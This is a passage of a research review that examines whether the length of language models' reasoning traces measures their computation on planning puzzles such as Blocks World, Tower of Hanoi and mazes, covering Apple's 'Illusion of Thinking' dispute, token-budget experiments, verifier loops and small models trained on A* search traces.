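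None of this applies to Blocks World. The 2*N* − 1 method solves all of Apple's problems with an even number of blocks, so a plan always exists for them.

### Whether plan length measures difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues compare puzzles by the number of moves, which they call compositional depth. They found it odd that Claude solves five-disk Hanoi, with 31 moves, almost perfectly but fails on an 11-move River Crossing problem. Lawsen replies that Hanoi takes many moves but hardly any thought per move, while Blocks World takes few moves but offers far more choices. The general point is sound, and the corridor and Miconic results in earlier sections support it.

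However, his figures for Blocks World don't fit Apple's version. He says the number of options per move grows with the square of the number of blocks. That is true on an open table, but Apple's version has only three positions. At most three blocks are on top, and each can go to two places, so there are at most six possible moves at each step. He also cites the NP-hardness of finding shortest plans, but the proof covers arbitrary problems on an open table, while Apple's problems all follow one pattern that can be solved with an easy method.

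A better version of the objection is that the prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid plan. A model that followed the instruction might find a valid plan and then use thousands of tokens looking for a shorter one. This objection applies directly to Blocks World, and it affects the token counts more than the accuracy. It could explain some of the rise in token use, but it is harder to use it to explain why a model would write less on larger problems or end up with no valid plan.

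Apple's revised paper responds that the comparison of choices per move holds only for large puzzles. An 11-move River Crossing problem has a far smaller search space than a 255-move Hanoi problem, yet the models do worse on it. The paper suggests that the models had seen few River Crossing examples in training, and now recommends using its difficulty measure only within a single type of puzzle. This sensible change concedes much of Lawsen's general point.

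### What the revised version changed

The revised paper keeps its main conclusions but states some of them more cautiously. It describes accuracy after the collapse as "near-zero", where the June text had "complete collapse", and reports that token use rises and then falls in most experiments instead of all of them. The conference version has an appendix section responding to the main criticisms. It also adds another pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, and leaves out responses that didn't follow the requested format.

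The puzzle sizes at which both kinds of model fail completely also changed. For Hanoi, the threshold went from more than 15 disks to eight or more. This matters for the dispute because an answer for 16 disks would take about 650,000 tokens, ten times the cap, while an answer for eight takes a few thousand.

Apple also reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, to check whether random choices over a long answer caused the collapse. At this setting R1 failed from eight disks in Hanoi and from four blocks in Blocks World. With ordinary sampling it lasted until nine disks and 30 blocks, so random sampling evidently wasn't the main cause.

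For Blocks World, though, the test is weak. It uses one problem per size, and at temperature zero a model gives much the same answer every time, so accuracy at each size is close to either 0% or 100%. A "collapse" at four blocks may mean only that the most likely trace contained a mistake, which is unsurprising when ordinary sampling fails more than half the time.

The revised paper also extends a June experiment in which Apple put the standard algorithm for Hanoi in the prompt. The collapse came at about the same puzzle size as without the algorithm, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding them. The revised paper reports the same result for Checker Jumping, but the pseudocode it supplied there tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search. Apple didn't try this with Blocks World. Supplying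 the 2*N* − 1 method there would have been the most useful version of the experiment, because it would have separated failure to find a plan from failure to execute one on a puzzle with short answers.

### Why token use might fall

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think that models in some sense recognise a problem as beyond them and stop devoting tokens to it. In their own Hanoi experiment, token use fell similarly from about eight disks. They measured tokens per request as well as in total, since a run that fails at its first request has a small total. The average per request also fell. Each request asked for only a few moves, so the prospect of a very long answer can't easily explain this drop. But if later requests in a run take more tokens than early ones, runs that fail early will lower this average too.

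A second experiment makes the explanation look less general. Two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves on the same puzzle. They did worse than the single model, struggling with as few as four disks, but their token use stayed high. They mostly made legal moves back and forth without making progress. Whether Gemini wrote less when it failed therefore depended on whether it worked alone or in a pair.

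There is also evidence that giving up can take a lot of tokens. *TopoBench* (2026) sorted 900 traces from DeepSeek V3.2 on puzzles about connections and regions.

| Outcome | Traces | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 308 | 21,801 |
| Openly gave up | 464 | 42,425 |
| Failed in another way | 128 | 34,632 |

Every trace in which the model gave up was at least 22,000 tokens long. Harder puzzles lead to both longer traces and more giving up, which may explain part of the difference. Still, this model gave up after long attempts, the opposite of what Apple's curves would suggest if a short trace meant giving up.

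The best-supported explanation for the fall in token use on Hanoi is that the model changes strategy, replacing a long calculation with a short description and a guess. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) reran Apple's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From nine disks upwards, the model wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. The blogger Sean Goedecke saw complaints about tedium in R1's output even with fewer disks. He argues that models work through a puzzle of a few dozen moves but look for a shortcut when a puzzle takes thousands. Apple's researchers could have found this change of strategy by reading the models' traces. Chan considers it good judgment, since a person facing 1,023 moves would also write a program.

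Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly attribute the collapse to the experimental setup and call it an "agentic gap". Their argument is a persuasive criticism of Apple's broader claims about reasoning. It is less relevant to whether reasoning tokens measure computation, because a model that delegates the work to a program isn't doing that computation in its reasoning text.

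The third possibility is that models learned to stop before their traces got very long, because very long traces seldom earned a reward in training. This habit alone would make token use level off as puzzles grow. For token use to fall, something about the larger puzzles would also have to trigger an earlier stop, which would make this explanation hard to distinguish from a change of strategy.

These accounts should make different predictions for Blocks World. A 30-block answer has 59 moves, so its length gives a model little reason not to write it out. The model might still avoid tracking 30 blocks through all those moves, which could take 15,000 tokens. But neither Chan nor Lawsen nor Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this puzzle. Checking the explanation would require traces from the sizes at which token use drops, and the ones discussed above come from two-disk and two-pair puzzles.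 For now, a change of strategy is a good explanation for the drop on Hanoi but only a guess for Blocks World.

The type of mistake may also differ between the puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on all four puzzles at sizes 1 to 7 and tested them at sizes 8 to 10. On Hanoi and River Crossing, most failures were illegal moves. On Blocks World, the models mostly returned to an earlier arrangement, which suggests they had learned the rules but not how to make progress. Accuracy on Blocks World also fell gradually beyond the training sizes, without a sudden collapse. These models are far smaller than Claude or R1 and were trained directly on the puzzles, so the comparison is loose.

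### Later models

The thresholds in Apple's paper apply to models from early 2025. Gemini models have since solved Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks, so there is no general barrier at 30 or 40 blocks. Newer models start to fail at larger sizes, but GPT-5 still lost accuracy as problems grew in *BeyondBench*, scoring 71.68% on the hardest group of problems.

The later Blocksworld tests all used an open table, where clearing blocks away is always safe. Apple's version has only three positions, which removes that option, so the solver has to plan for where each block will be needed next. High scores on an open table don't show how well the newer models can do that.

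## Changing the budget or spending it another way

Apple's token counts show how much the models wrote, but not what would have happened if they had written more or less on the same puzzle. Hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so length and failure can go together even when extra tokens help. To find out what the tokens contribute, an experimenter has to change the budget and leave the problem alone. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes a clean way to do this: assign runs of the same model on the same problem to different budgets at random, ask for the final answer in the same way each time, and estimate

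p(correct | do(*B* = *b*), model, problem),

where do(*B* = *b*) means that the experimenter set the budget to *b*.

Few planning studies come close to this design. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, left the output limit at each provider's default. Researchers have intervened in several other ways, but each changes something besides the number of tokens.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What else changes |
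|---|---|---|
| Lower cap | Ends the run after a set number of tokens | Some runs never reach an answer |
| Forced stop | Closes the trace and adds words such as "Final Answer:" | The model answers from unfinished work |
| Forced continuation | Removes the end marker and adds "Wait" | The added word hints at a mistake |
| No reasoning text | Makes the model answer at once | The model works in a way its training may not have favoured |
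| Many samples | Runs the same prompt repeatedly and picks one answer | Someone has to choose the answer |
| Verifier loop | Checks the plan, returns the error and asks again | The model receives information it didn't generate |

### Lowering the cap

The cap experiment that takes the least compute reuses saved responses instead of running the model again. *Budget Internalization* (2026) counts each saved response as a success at a given budget only if it is correct and finished within that budget. A correct 6,000-token response therefore counts as a failure at 4,000 tokens and a success at 8,000. The resulting success curve can never fall as the budget grows, because every response that fits a low cap also fits a higher one. The curve shows how many tokens successful runs take, but it can't show whether the model would have done as well by stopping sooner.

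Forced answers solve that problem. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) pauses each unfinished run every 8,192 tokens, copies the text so far, and forces an answer from the copy while the original run continues. One run gives results at 16 budgets, up to about 128,000 tokens. The tasks include Sokoban, so this is one of the closest things to a proper sweep of token caps on planning tasks. The 3.9-point gain it reports on Sokoban comes from a new method, not a larger budget.

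*Sanzaru* (2026) gives a clearer result. It is a cooperative game in which agents with different information have to deal with a bomb. Its harder problems require several actions that stay correct as the bomb changes, though it isn't a classical planning task. Qwen-3.8-Flash played the same 216 games under three settings. It won 20.4% with reasoning off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap. On the harder problems, its win rate rose from 8.3% with reasoning off to 50.0% with no cap.

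Here the extra tokens clearly caused the improvement, but the first 4,096 mostly helped the teams act at all. Going from no reasoning to 4,096 tokens cut the number of games that ran out of time from 75 to 41, while wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Play became more accurate only when the cap was removed.

A cap has no effect if the model never reaches it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a budget of either 32,000 or 4,000 reasoning tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn with the larger budget and 387 with the smaller, so the paper treats the two settings as repeat samples of one model. Asking for a certain length in the prompt is no more reliable. When Verma asked Qwen3-8B for 256 tokens of reasoning on school mathematics problems, it used 433, and when he asked for 1,024, it used 735.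 Accuracy stayed flat, but token use rose only about 70% when the requested length quadrupled.

*Budget Internalization* argues that training a model under a fixed budget improves its accuracy within that budget but reduces how much it gains from a larger one. If a model trained with a 4,000-token limit stops improving at 4,000 tokens, a model trained differently may still benefit from longer reasoning on the same problems.

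Very tight caps have the opposite problem. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), Qwen3-8B solved 87.0% of the same kind of school problems with reasoning off and a 256-token cap. With reasoning on, it scored lower even with twice the tokens. The reasoning and the answer share the cap, so this result is weak evidence of how much a trace helps when the model can finish it.

Stopping early can also save tokens with little loss in success rate, if it mostly ends runs that would have failed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) recorded models acting in four environments, including Sokoban on an 8×8 grid with 2,500 tokens per game. It then replayed each run and asked the model at every turn how much more budget it needed, or whether the task had become impossible. Ending runs when the model answered "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage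 points. Earlier warnings would save more, but on failed runs the models mostly still predicted success after using 60% of the budget.

### Forcing a model to continue

The best-documented experiments with forced continuation use mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about planning. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. They added "Wait" if a model was about to finish early, and forced an answer when it reached the budget. The score of a 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000, 53.8% at 8,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000.

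The levelling off is convincing, but the decline at the end is not. A drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60, even though each problem had a single fixed answer at each budget and the number correct could only change by whole problems. The paper also reports that 79 answers changed from right to wrong after 12,000 tokens and 24 changed the other way. That is a net loss of 55 correct answers, but 55.8% of 60 problems is only about 33, so the counts can't come from the same runs as the accuracy figures.

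*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) provides better evidence that extra tokens can do harm. Repeated use of "Wait" lengthened a small model's AIME traces from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, and accuracy fell steadily. The added word itself probably accounts for some of the drop. It prompts the model to reconsider what it has just written, which is useful after a mistake but risky after a correct answer. In a planning experiment, a verifier could check the plan first and force continuation only when the plan is wrong.

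Results were more favourable on Countdown, a search puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, usually after trying several combinations. *SkillFactory* (2025) let three versions of a model generate up to 4,096 tokens, then added a cue for another attempt and allowed up to 8,192 in total. The version the paper trained to make separate attempts and review them rose from 17.5% to 22.8%. A version trained on R1's outputs rose from 7.1% to 11.8%, and one trained only by reinforcement learning rose from 13.8% to 15.0%. Extra tokens helped most where training had taught the model how to use them. Some of the gain, though, came from interrupting models that were stuck repeating themselves, rather than from the extra tokens.

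Training can also make traces shorter. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) cut Qwen-8B's average trace length on mathematics problems from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.7%. A model can evidently reach that accuracy without most of the original tokens. They may still have helped the original model, because the training changed the model as well as the trace length.

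### Giving the model a written method

Telling a model how to solve Blocksworld reduces its token use and raises its accuracy. Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, gave o1-mini 50 new problems with five or six blocks and optimal plans of 16 to 18 actions. In some runs the prompt also contained a reusable strategy that described the domain and listed its main constraints, general instructions and likely mistakes. o1-preview wrote three of these strategies after seeing one example problem. The researchers wrote the fourth, the table-first procedure.

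| Solver | First attempt | After four more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 30% | 68% |
| o1-mini with a generated strategy (average of three) | 46% | 90% |
| o1-mini with the handwritten strategy | 98% | 100% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 100% |

The generated strategies reduced o1-mini's reasoning by about 2,000 tokens per problem on the first attempt, or 30%, and the handwritten one reduced it by over 4,000. These figures imply that o1-mini used roughly 6,700 tokens without a strategy and fewer than 2,700 with the handwritten one. By the earlier estimates, the table-first procedure takes 800 to 1,200 tokens at these problem sizes, so if o1-mini used close to 2,700, it still used at least twice as many as the procedure requires.

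Borro and colleagues found no notable difference in length between successful and failed attempts, so the traces are not shorter simply because more attempts succeeded. The wording of the problem, the model and the rules also stayed the same. But o1-mini no longer had to find a method, and this removed well over half of its reasoning tokens. It could have been using those tokens to compare plans, follow a clumsy method or repeat itself. OpenAI hides the trace, so the experiment can't distinguish these.

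In the Tower of Hanoi tests by Shojaee and colleagues, supplying the algorithm made little difference, which pointed to trouble with execution. o1-mini, by contrast, had trouble choosing a method. It could execute the table-first procedure almost perfectly on five or six blocks but mostly failed without it. Familiarity with a textbook puzzle therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the textbook method, and a long trace doesn't make up for a bad method. Five attempts without a strategy solved fewer problems than one attempt with the handwritten strategy.

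The quality of the advice matters. One generated strategy raised the first-attempt score only from 30% to 32%. Generating a strategy also uses tokens, but the user can reuse it on every later problem in the domain.

### Buying more attempts for the same money

A user can spend a token budget on many short answers instead of one long trace. In mathematics, people often then choose the most common answer. That works badly for planning, where two correct plans may differ in every action, but a verifier can accept the first valid plan. Shojaee and colleagues made this kind of comparison between long traces and repeated short answers at equal numbers of tokens. Comparing them at equal price is often more useful when the models differ in cost per token.

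In the journal version of their o1 study, Valmeekam and colleagues include a case study in which other ways of using test-time compute did as well as o1 at the same price. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an older comparison of this kind on the Game of 24, in which the solver has to make 24 from four numbers. A published tree-search method, which asks a language model to propose and rate intermediate steps, solved 74% of the problems at an average cost of $0.74 each. That would pay for about 150 ordinary prompts with written reasoning. The researchers instead asked for 150 direct answers to each problem, which should cost no more, and checked them with a reliable verifier. This solved 70% of the problems, so guessing and checking provided most of the apparent benefit of organised search.

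This approach works only if the cheaper model is sometimes right. At the average prices reported earlier, one o1-preview answer costs as much as 65 GPT-4o answers. GPT-4o solved none of the 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems, so its true success rate is plausibly no higher than about 1 in 200. At that rate, 65 attempts per problem would solve at most 28% of the problems, compared with 52.8% for o1-preview. An equal-price result on one set of problems therefore doesn't hold for another set where the cheaper model almost never succeeds.

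A model can also make its attempts in sequence, with each prompt containing the previous answer. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three models on AIME 2025 and found that a majority vote over independent attempts did better than sequential attempts for all three. *ReAPO* (2026) found that sequential attempts did better at large budgets when a verifier's verdict guided the second attempt. Pairs of attempts matched 2,048 independent ones with about 1.7 times fewer responses. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help when the model has reliable evidence that they failed. Both results concern mathematics.

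Another option is to spend tokens on translating the problem into PDDL, as *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) does with a system of language-model agents. On four sets of PlanBench problems, GPT-5-mini averaged 91.6% with this system and 76.6% without it, while Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% either way. The comparison doesn't equalise tokens, but it suggests that the best use of a budget depends on how well the model already plans.

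### Returning a verifier's errors

Putting o1-preview in a loop with a verifier produced the largest gain of any intervention on Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this on the 110 longer problems in their October 2024 follow-up. o1-preview proposed a plan and the verifier checked it. If the plan failed, o1-preview received the verifier's feedback and tried again, for up to seven rounds.

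| | o1-preview alone | With the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 26 of 110 (23.6%) | 108 of 110 (98.2%) |
| Total cost | $52.12 | $139.36 |
| Cost per problem | $0.47 | $1.27 |
| Cost per solved problem | $2.00 | $1.29 |

The loop cost 2.7 times as much as o1-preview alone and solved more than four times as many problems, so the cost per solved problem fell. The 82 additional plans cost $87.24, or about $1.06 each. The user also knows which two problems remain unsolved. With o1-preview alone, someone would still have to find the 26 valid plans among the 110 answers.

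The verifier adds almost no computation, but it provides two kinds of information. Its verdict shows whether to stop or try again, and its error message shows what went wrong. A perfect solver could work out both from the rules and starting state already in the Blocksworld prompt, but o1-preview often couldn't, so a reliable check is valuable.

Repeated attempts alone probably don't explain the whole gain. If o1-preview had an independent 23.6% chance on each try, eight tries (a first and seven more) would solve 1 − 0.764⁸, or about 88%, of the problems. The real figure would be lower because some problems were surely harder than others. At that rate, stopping at the first success would also take an average of about 3.7 tries per problem, whereas the loop cost only as much as 2.7 ordinary passes. The feedback therefore seems to have improved later attempts, though the first-attempt rate comes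 from just 26 successes and the price of an attempt may have changed between rounds.

Borro and colleagues tested this on o1-mini and got a different result. Their error message gave the first action that couldn't be carried out and the state just before it. Without a strategy, o1-mini had solved 68% of the problems after four rounds of these messages, compared with 62% when the researchers only repeated the original prompt after each failure. With the generated strategies, the averages were 90% with the detailed messages and 89% with the repeated prompt. The detailed message added at most a few solved problems out of 50, and nearly all of the gain came from trying again after a failure and stopping after a success.

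The two results may both be right. In a 40-action plan with one mistake near the end, an error message lets a capable model keep most of its work. A weaker model with a bad method might repair one action and fail at the next. This explanation is a guess, and repeating the prompt on the 110 longer problems would test it.

Feedback helps most when it contains information the solver couldn't have known. In the coding tests of *Interaction Scaling* (2026), performance levelled off at larger budgets both with longer reasoning and with a perfect verifier picking the best of many samples. Methods that showed the model the results of running its code kept improving. Running code can reveal information missing from the prompt, whereas a Blocksworld verifier only corrects the model's mistakes in tracking the blocks.

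Knowing which moves are valid isn't enough to solve a planning problem. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models an external checker that supplied only valid moves in sliding-tile puzzles, but none of the models solved a puzzle. GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves on average but got only about six moves closer to the goal, and most models ended up in loops. Even with the checker, the models had no good way to choose between valid moves.

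*Search, Fail, Recover* has a design that could help separate the effect of information from that of computation on Blocksworld. When its model backtracks from a faulty step, the software returns it to an earlier point in the trace. One version deletes the failed branch, and another adds a short note with the reason for the failure and the actions at the start and end of the branch. Comparing the two would show how much a record of the failed branch helps the model.

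### Continuing a trace or starting again

Suppose a model has already written 10,000 tokens without finding a plan. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) gives a rule for what to do next. If *s*(*k*) is the chance of solving the problem within *k* tokens, then *h* further tokens add

*s*(*k* + *h*) − *s*(*k*) by continuing, and (1 − *s*(*k*)) · *s*(*h*) by starting again.

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time within 10,000 tokens and 50% within 20,000. Giving the unfinished 70% of runs another 10,000 tokens adds 20 percentage points, and restarting them with the same budget adds 0.7 × 30, or 21. The two options are about equal, so the first 10,000 tokens have brought an unfinished run no closer to a solution. If the figure at 20,000 tokens were 70%, continuing would add 40 points and would be much better than restarting.

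That rule treats the tokens already spent as gone. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, asks a stricter question, which is whether the unfinished trace was worth what it cost. He cut traces at points from 16 to 8,192 tokens and sampled four or more continuations from each cut, with 1,024 further reasoning tokens. He also ran fresh attempts and compared the two at the same total:

advantage(*t*) = *p*(*t*; *B*) − *R*(*t* + *B*).

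Here *p* is the success rate after continuing from token *t* with *B* more tokens, and *R* is the success rate of a fresh attempt with *t* + *B* tokens. Without *R*, a jump in *p* might be mistaken for a breakthrough when the remaining work had only become short enough to fit in *B* tokens.

Bulut applied this to 89 mathematics problems and two small models, or 178 combinations. Only one combination met his criteria for a partial trace that makes a solution reachable when fresh attempts, even longer ones, do not. Continuing beat restarting in all nine cases where he could match the total tokens exactly, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points. But those cases came from traces whose continuations had already succeeded at a high rate, so they are weak evidence about a typical trace. Fresh attempts with larger budgets usually reached the same success threshold, so in these cases the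 partial trace mostly saved tokens.

Restarting can be better when the trace contains an early mistake. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that a model tends to justify a wrong assumption later in the trace instead of revising it, and that cutting the trace before the mistake can let the model try another approach.

The same control would work well on Blocksworld, with an open model whose trace the experimenter can cut:

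1. Generate new problems that the model solves some of the time, and use a classical planner to record each one's optimal plan length and node expansions.
2. Save one long trace per problem, whether or not it succeeds, and cut it after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.
3. From each cut, sample 20 continuations of 2,000 tokens, force an answer if necessary, and check every plan with VAL.
4. Run 20 fresh attempts for each matching total, so that a cut at 4,000 tokens competes with fresh attempts of 6,000.
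5. Run 20 more fresh attempts of only 2,000 tokens, to see whether the partial trace contributed anything at all.

If 14 of the 20 continuations from 4,000 tokens succeeded, compared with 9 of the 6,000-token attempts and 2 of the 2,000-token attempts, the first 4,000 tokens would have been well worth generating. If the continuations did no better than the 2,000-token attempts, the first 4,000 tokens would have been wasted on that problem.

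In Blocksworld, unlike in mathematics, an experimenter can also take the arrangement of blocks partway through a plan and present it as a new problem with the same goal. A model following the table-first procedure needs only the current arrangement and the goal, so it should do about as well from the new problem as from the full trace. A model that has been searching should do better with the full trace, because the trace also records which alternatives failed. The difference should be largest when the problems have shared deadlocks and the checker accepts only shortest plans. The full trace might instead help because it contains a draft of the remaining plan. To rule this out, the experimenter could keep the draft, delete the rejected alternatives, and sample the continuations again.

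## Small models trained on records of search

Cutting and continuing a large model's trace can show whether the trace is useful, but not whether its steps are correct. The trace is ordinary prose, few people outside the company that trained the model know its training data, and there is no reference trace to compare it with. Some researchers avoid these problems by training small transformers from scratch on the written steps of a search algorithm. The researchers know all the training data, a program can check every step the model writes, and the algorithm gives the correct trace length for each problem.

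### Writing A* as text

The usual choice is A* ("A star"), a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It keeps an open list of states it has generated but not yet expanded, and a closed list of states it has expanded. For each state *n* it computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the cost of getting there from the start and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to go. At each step it expands the open state with the smallest *f*. On a grid, *h* is usually the number of columns plus the number of rows between a cell and the goal. Walls can only make the real path longer, so this estimate is never too high, and the path that A* returns is always a shortest one.

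In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) write each A\* operation as five tokens. The first is "create" when A\* puts a cell on the open list and "close" when it expands one. The other four are the cell's two coordinates, the cost so far and the estimated cost to go. Their three-by-three example has the start at (0, 2), the goal at (1, 0) and a wall at (1, 2).

| Trace | What A* does |
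|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | Lists the start, with at least three moves to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | Expands the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | Lists its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | Expands that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | Lists one new neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Lists another, which ties with the first at *f* = 3 |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | Expands the first |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | Lists the goal |
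| close 1 0 c3 c0 | Reaches the goal and stops |

The trace is 45 tokens long, five for each operation, and the plan that follows it (four cells, three moves) is 12. A* generated (1, 1) but never expanded it, although a path through that cell would have been just as short. The trace therefore records an alternative that the algorithm did not pursue.

### Searchformer and Stream of Search

Lehnert and colleagues, at Meta, trained some models to write A*'s search trace and then the plan, and others to write only the plan. On mazes, the plan-only models did much worse when they had 100,000 training examples or fewer. Even the smallest trace-writing model, with 15 million parameters, beat a much larger plan-only one. On more than 90% of the test mazes, the trace-writing models' output matched A*'s trace token for token, over thousands of tokens.

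The advantage was smaller on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes on a 7×7 grid. With 64 sampled responses per puzzle, a 45-million-parameter model found an optimal plan for 90.8% of the puzzles if it wrote traces and 86.8% if it didn't. A plan-only model with about 750 million parameters reached 92.2%.

To shorten the traces, the researchers then had the small trace-writing model generate 32 responses to each training puzzle. They kept the shortest response if it gave an optimal plan and was shorter than the original, and trained the model further on the results. After three rounds, the new model, Searchformer, found optimal plans for 93.7% of the test puzzles. Its traces on those puzzles were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. The length of an A* trace therefore measures A*'s effort on a puzzle, and another method may need less.

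Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, did something similar with the number puzzle Countdown. In one of their problems, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three operations: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. One of their search records goes through 31 operations before it reaches 18 by a different route. They trained one model on 500,000 direct solutions and another on 500,000 search records from 12 simple strategies. Only 57% of the search records reached the target, yet the model trained on them solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on direct solutions.

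The trace is necessary in this experiment, because a response counts as correct only if the winning operations appear in it. The states the model visited had an overlap score of 0.57 with those of the closest strategy, where 1 is complete agreement, so the model didn't simply copy one strategy. After further training that rewarded correct answers, it found solutions while visiting fewer states and solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the original strategies had failed on. A transformer can evidently learn to search in text, at least on a small puzzle.

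### Trace length in mazes

*Performative Thinking?* uses the same method to test whether trace length measures search effort. The researchers, from Arizona State University and Yale, generated 500,000 mazes on a 30×30 grid with Wilson's algorithm, which makes random mazes without loops. They trained a model of about 380 million parameters on the mazes, their A* traces and the solutions. The model solved 80% of 1,000 new mazes of the same kind. It solved five of 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. On some of the easiest of these, it reached its 32,000-token limit without giving a valid plan.

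Even on an empty grid, A* can expand more cells than the shortest path contains. In the paper's example, the goal is four moves away, and all eight cells in the rectangle between start and goal have the same *f*. A* expands all of them, which takes 25 operations, or 125 tokens. If the start and goal were in opposite corners of the 22×22 open area, the same behaviour would take about 4,800 tokens, still far below 32,000.

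*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same group, quantifies the pattern by correlating the length of the model's traces with the length of A*'s. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's measures only whether the two lengths put the problems in the same order. The unfamiliar mazes in this comparison are of the kind used for Searchformer, with randomly scattered walls and loops allowed.

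| Test mazes | Solved | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (familiar) | 79.9% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Searchformer-style (unfamiliar) | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.98 is almost perfect. The Pearson correlation may be much lower because a few runs went on far too long while the rest stayed close to A*'s length. Trace length was therefore a very good guide to how much work A* needed on familiar mazes, but no guide at all on unfamiliar ones. *Performative Thinking?* concludes that length reflects how close a problem is to the training data, and that the apparent link with difficulty comes from approximate recall.

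### Lengths on failed problems

That conclusion has a problem: the model solved none of the Searchformer-style mazes (0.0% in the table), so every length in that comparison comes from a failure. On empty grids, 95 of the 100 lengths also come from failures. A model that closes the wrong cells is no longer carrying out A*, so there is little reason to expect its trace to be as long as a correct one. Runs that reach the 32,000-token limit are cut off there, so their lengths only reflect the limit.

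Because a model can write 32,000 tokens about an empty grid, these failures prove that a long trace doesn't imply a hard problem or much useful search. But they can't show that length is unrelated to effort when a model succeeds. Testing that requires unfamiliar problems that the model can solve. The Wilson-trained model solved 83.2% of the mazes from Kruskal's algorithm and 54.0% of those from a depth-first method, both of which also produce mazes without loops. The correlation on only the solved mazes of these two kinds would be more useful than the one on mazes where the model always fails.

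The Sokoban results are a partial substitute, because Lehnert and colleagues separated the traces by outcome. When the trace-writing model found an optimal plan, its traces were about as long as A*'s. When it found a valid but longer plan, which happened in fewer than 5% of responses, its traces were much longer than A*'s. Failed runs also tended to be long for the commercial models in earlier sections. Averaging all the runs together would hide the close relationship between the model's trace lengths and A*'s when its plans were optimal.

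### Correct plans after invalid traces

A trace of the right length can still contain wrong steps, so Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that replays each trace and rejects it at the first operation that breaks the rules of A*, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. The program also rejects a trace that leads to a different plan from the one the model gives.

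On familiar Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the correct plans came after a fully valid trace. The link between correct plans and valid traces weakened on longer problems. The researchers separately trained a model on 50,000 mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, and tested it inside and outside that range.

| Length of A*'s trace (tokens) | Correct plans | Share of these with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
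| 0–1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

The paper takes this as evidence that the model has learned the style of A* without its mechanism. The sharp fall in accuracy just outside the training range supports that, since A* works at any length. The figures for trace validity are weaker evidence because the check is strict. If each of the 800 operations in a 4,000-token trace had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, 55% of such traces would contain an error. Nearly all the steps in those traces would still be right and could help the model find the path.

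### Training on another maze's trace

To find out whether the steps matter at all, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces in the training data. Each maze kept its own solution but got the A* trace of a different maze. They trained models on two kinds of maze and tested each model on five. (Drunkard's-walk mazes are open caves that a random walk carves out.)

| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
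|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct traces | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped traces | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze in the prompt, but they still did about as well as the models trained on correct traces, and sometimes far better. The search written in their traces therefore can't be the computation that finds the path. There is also no reason to expect longer traces for harder mazes, because the traces they were trained on came from other mazes.

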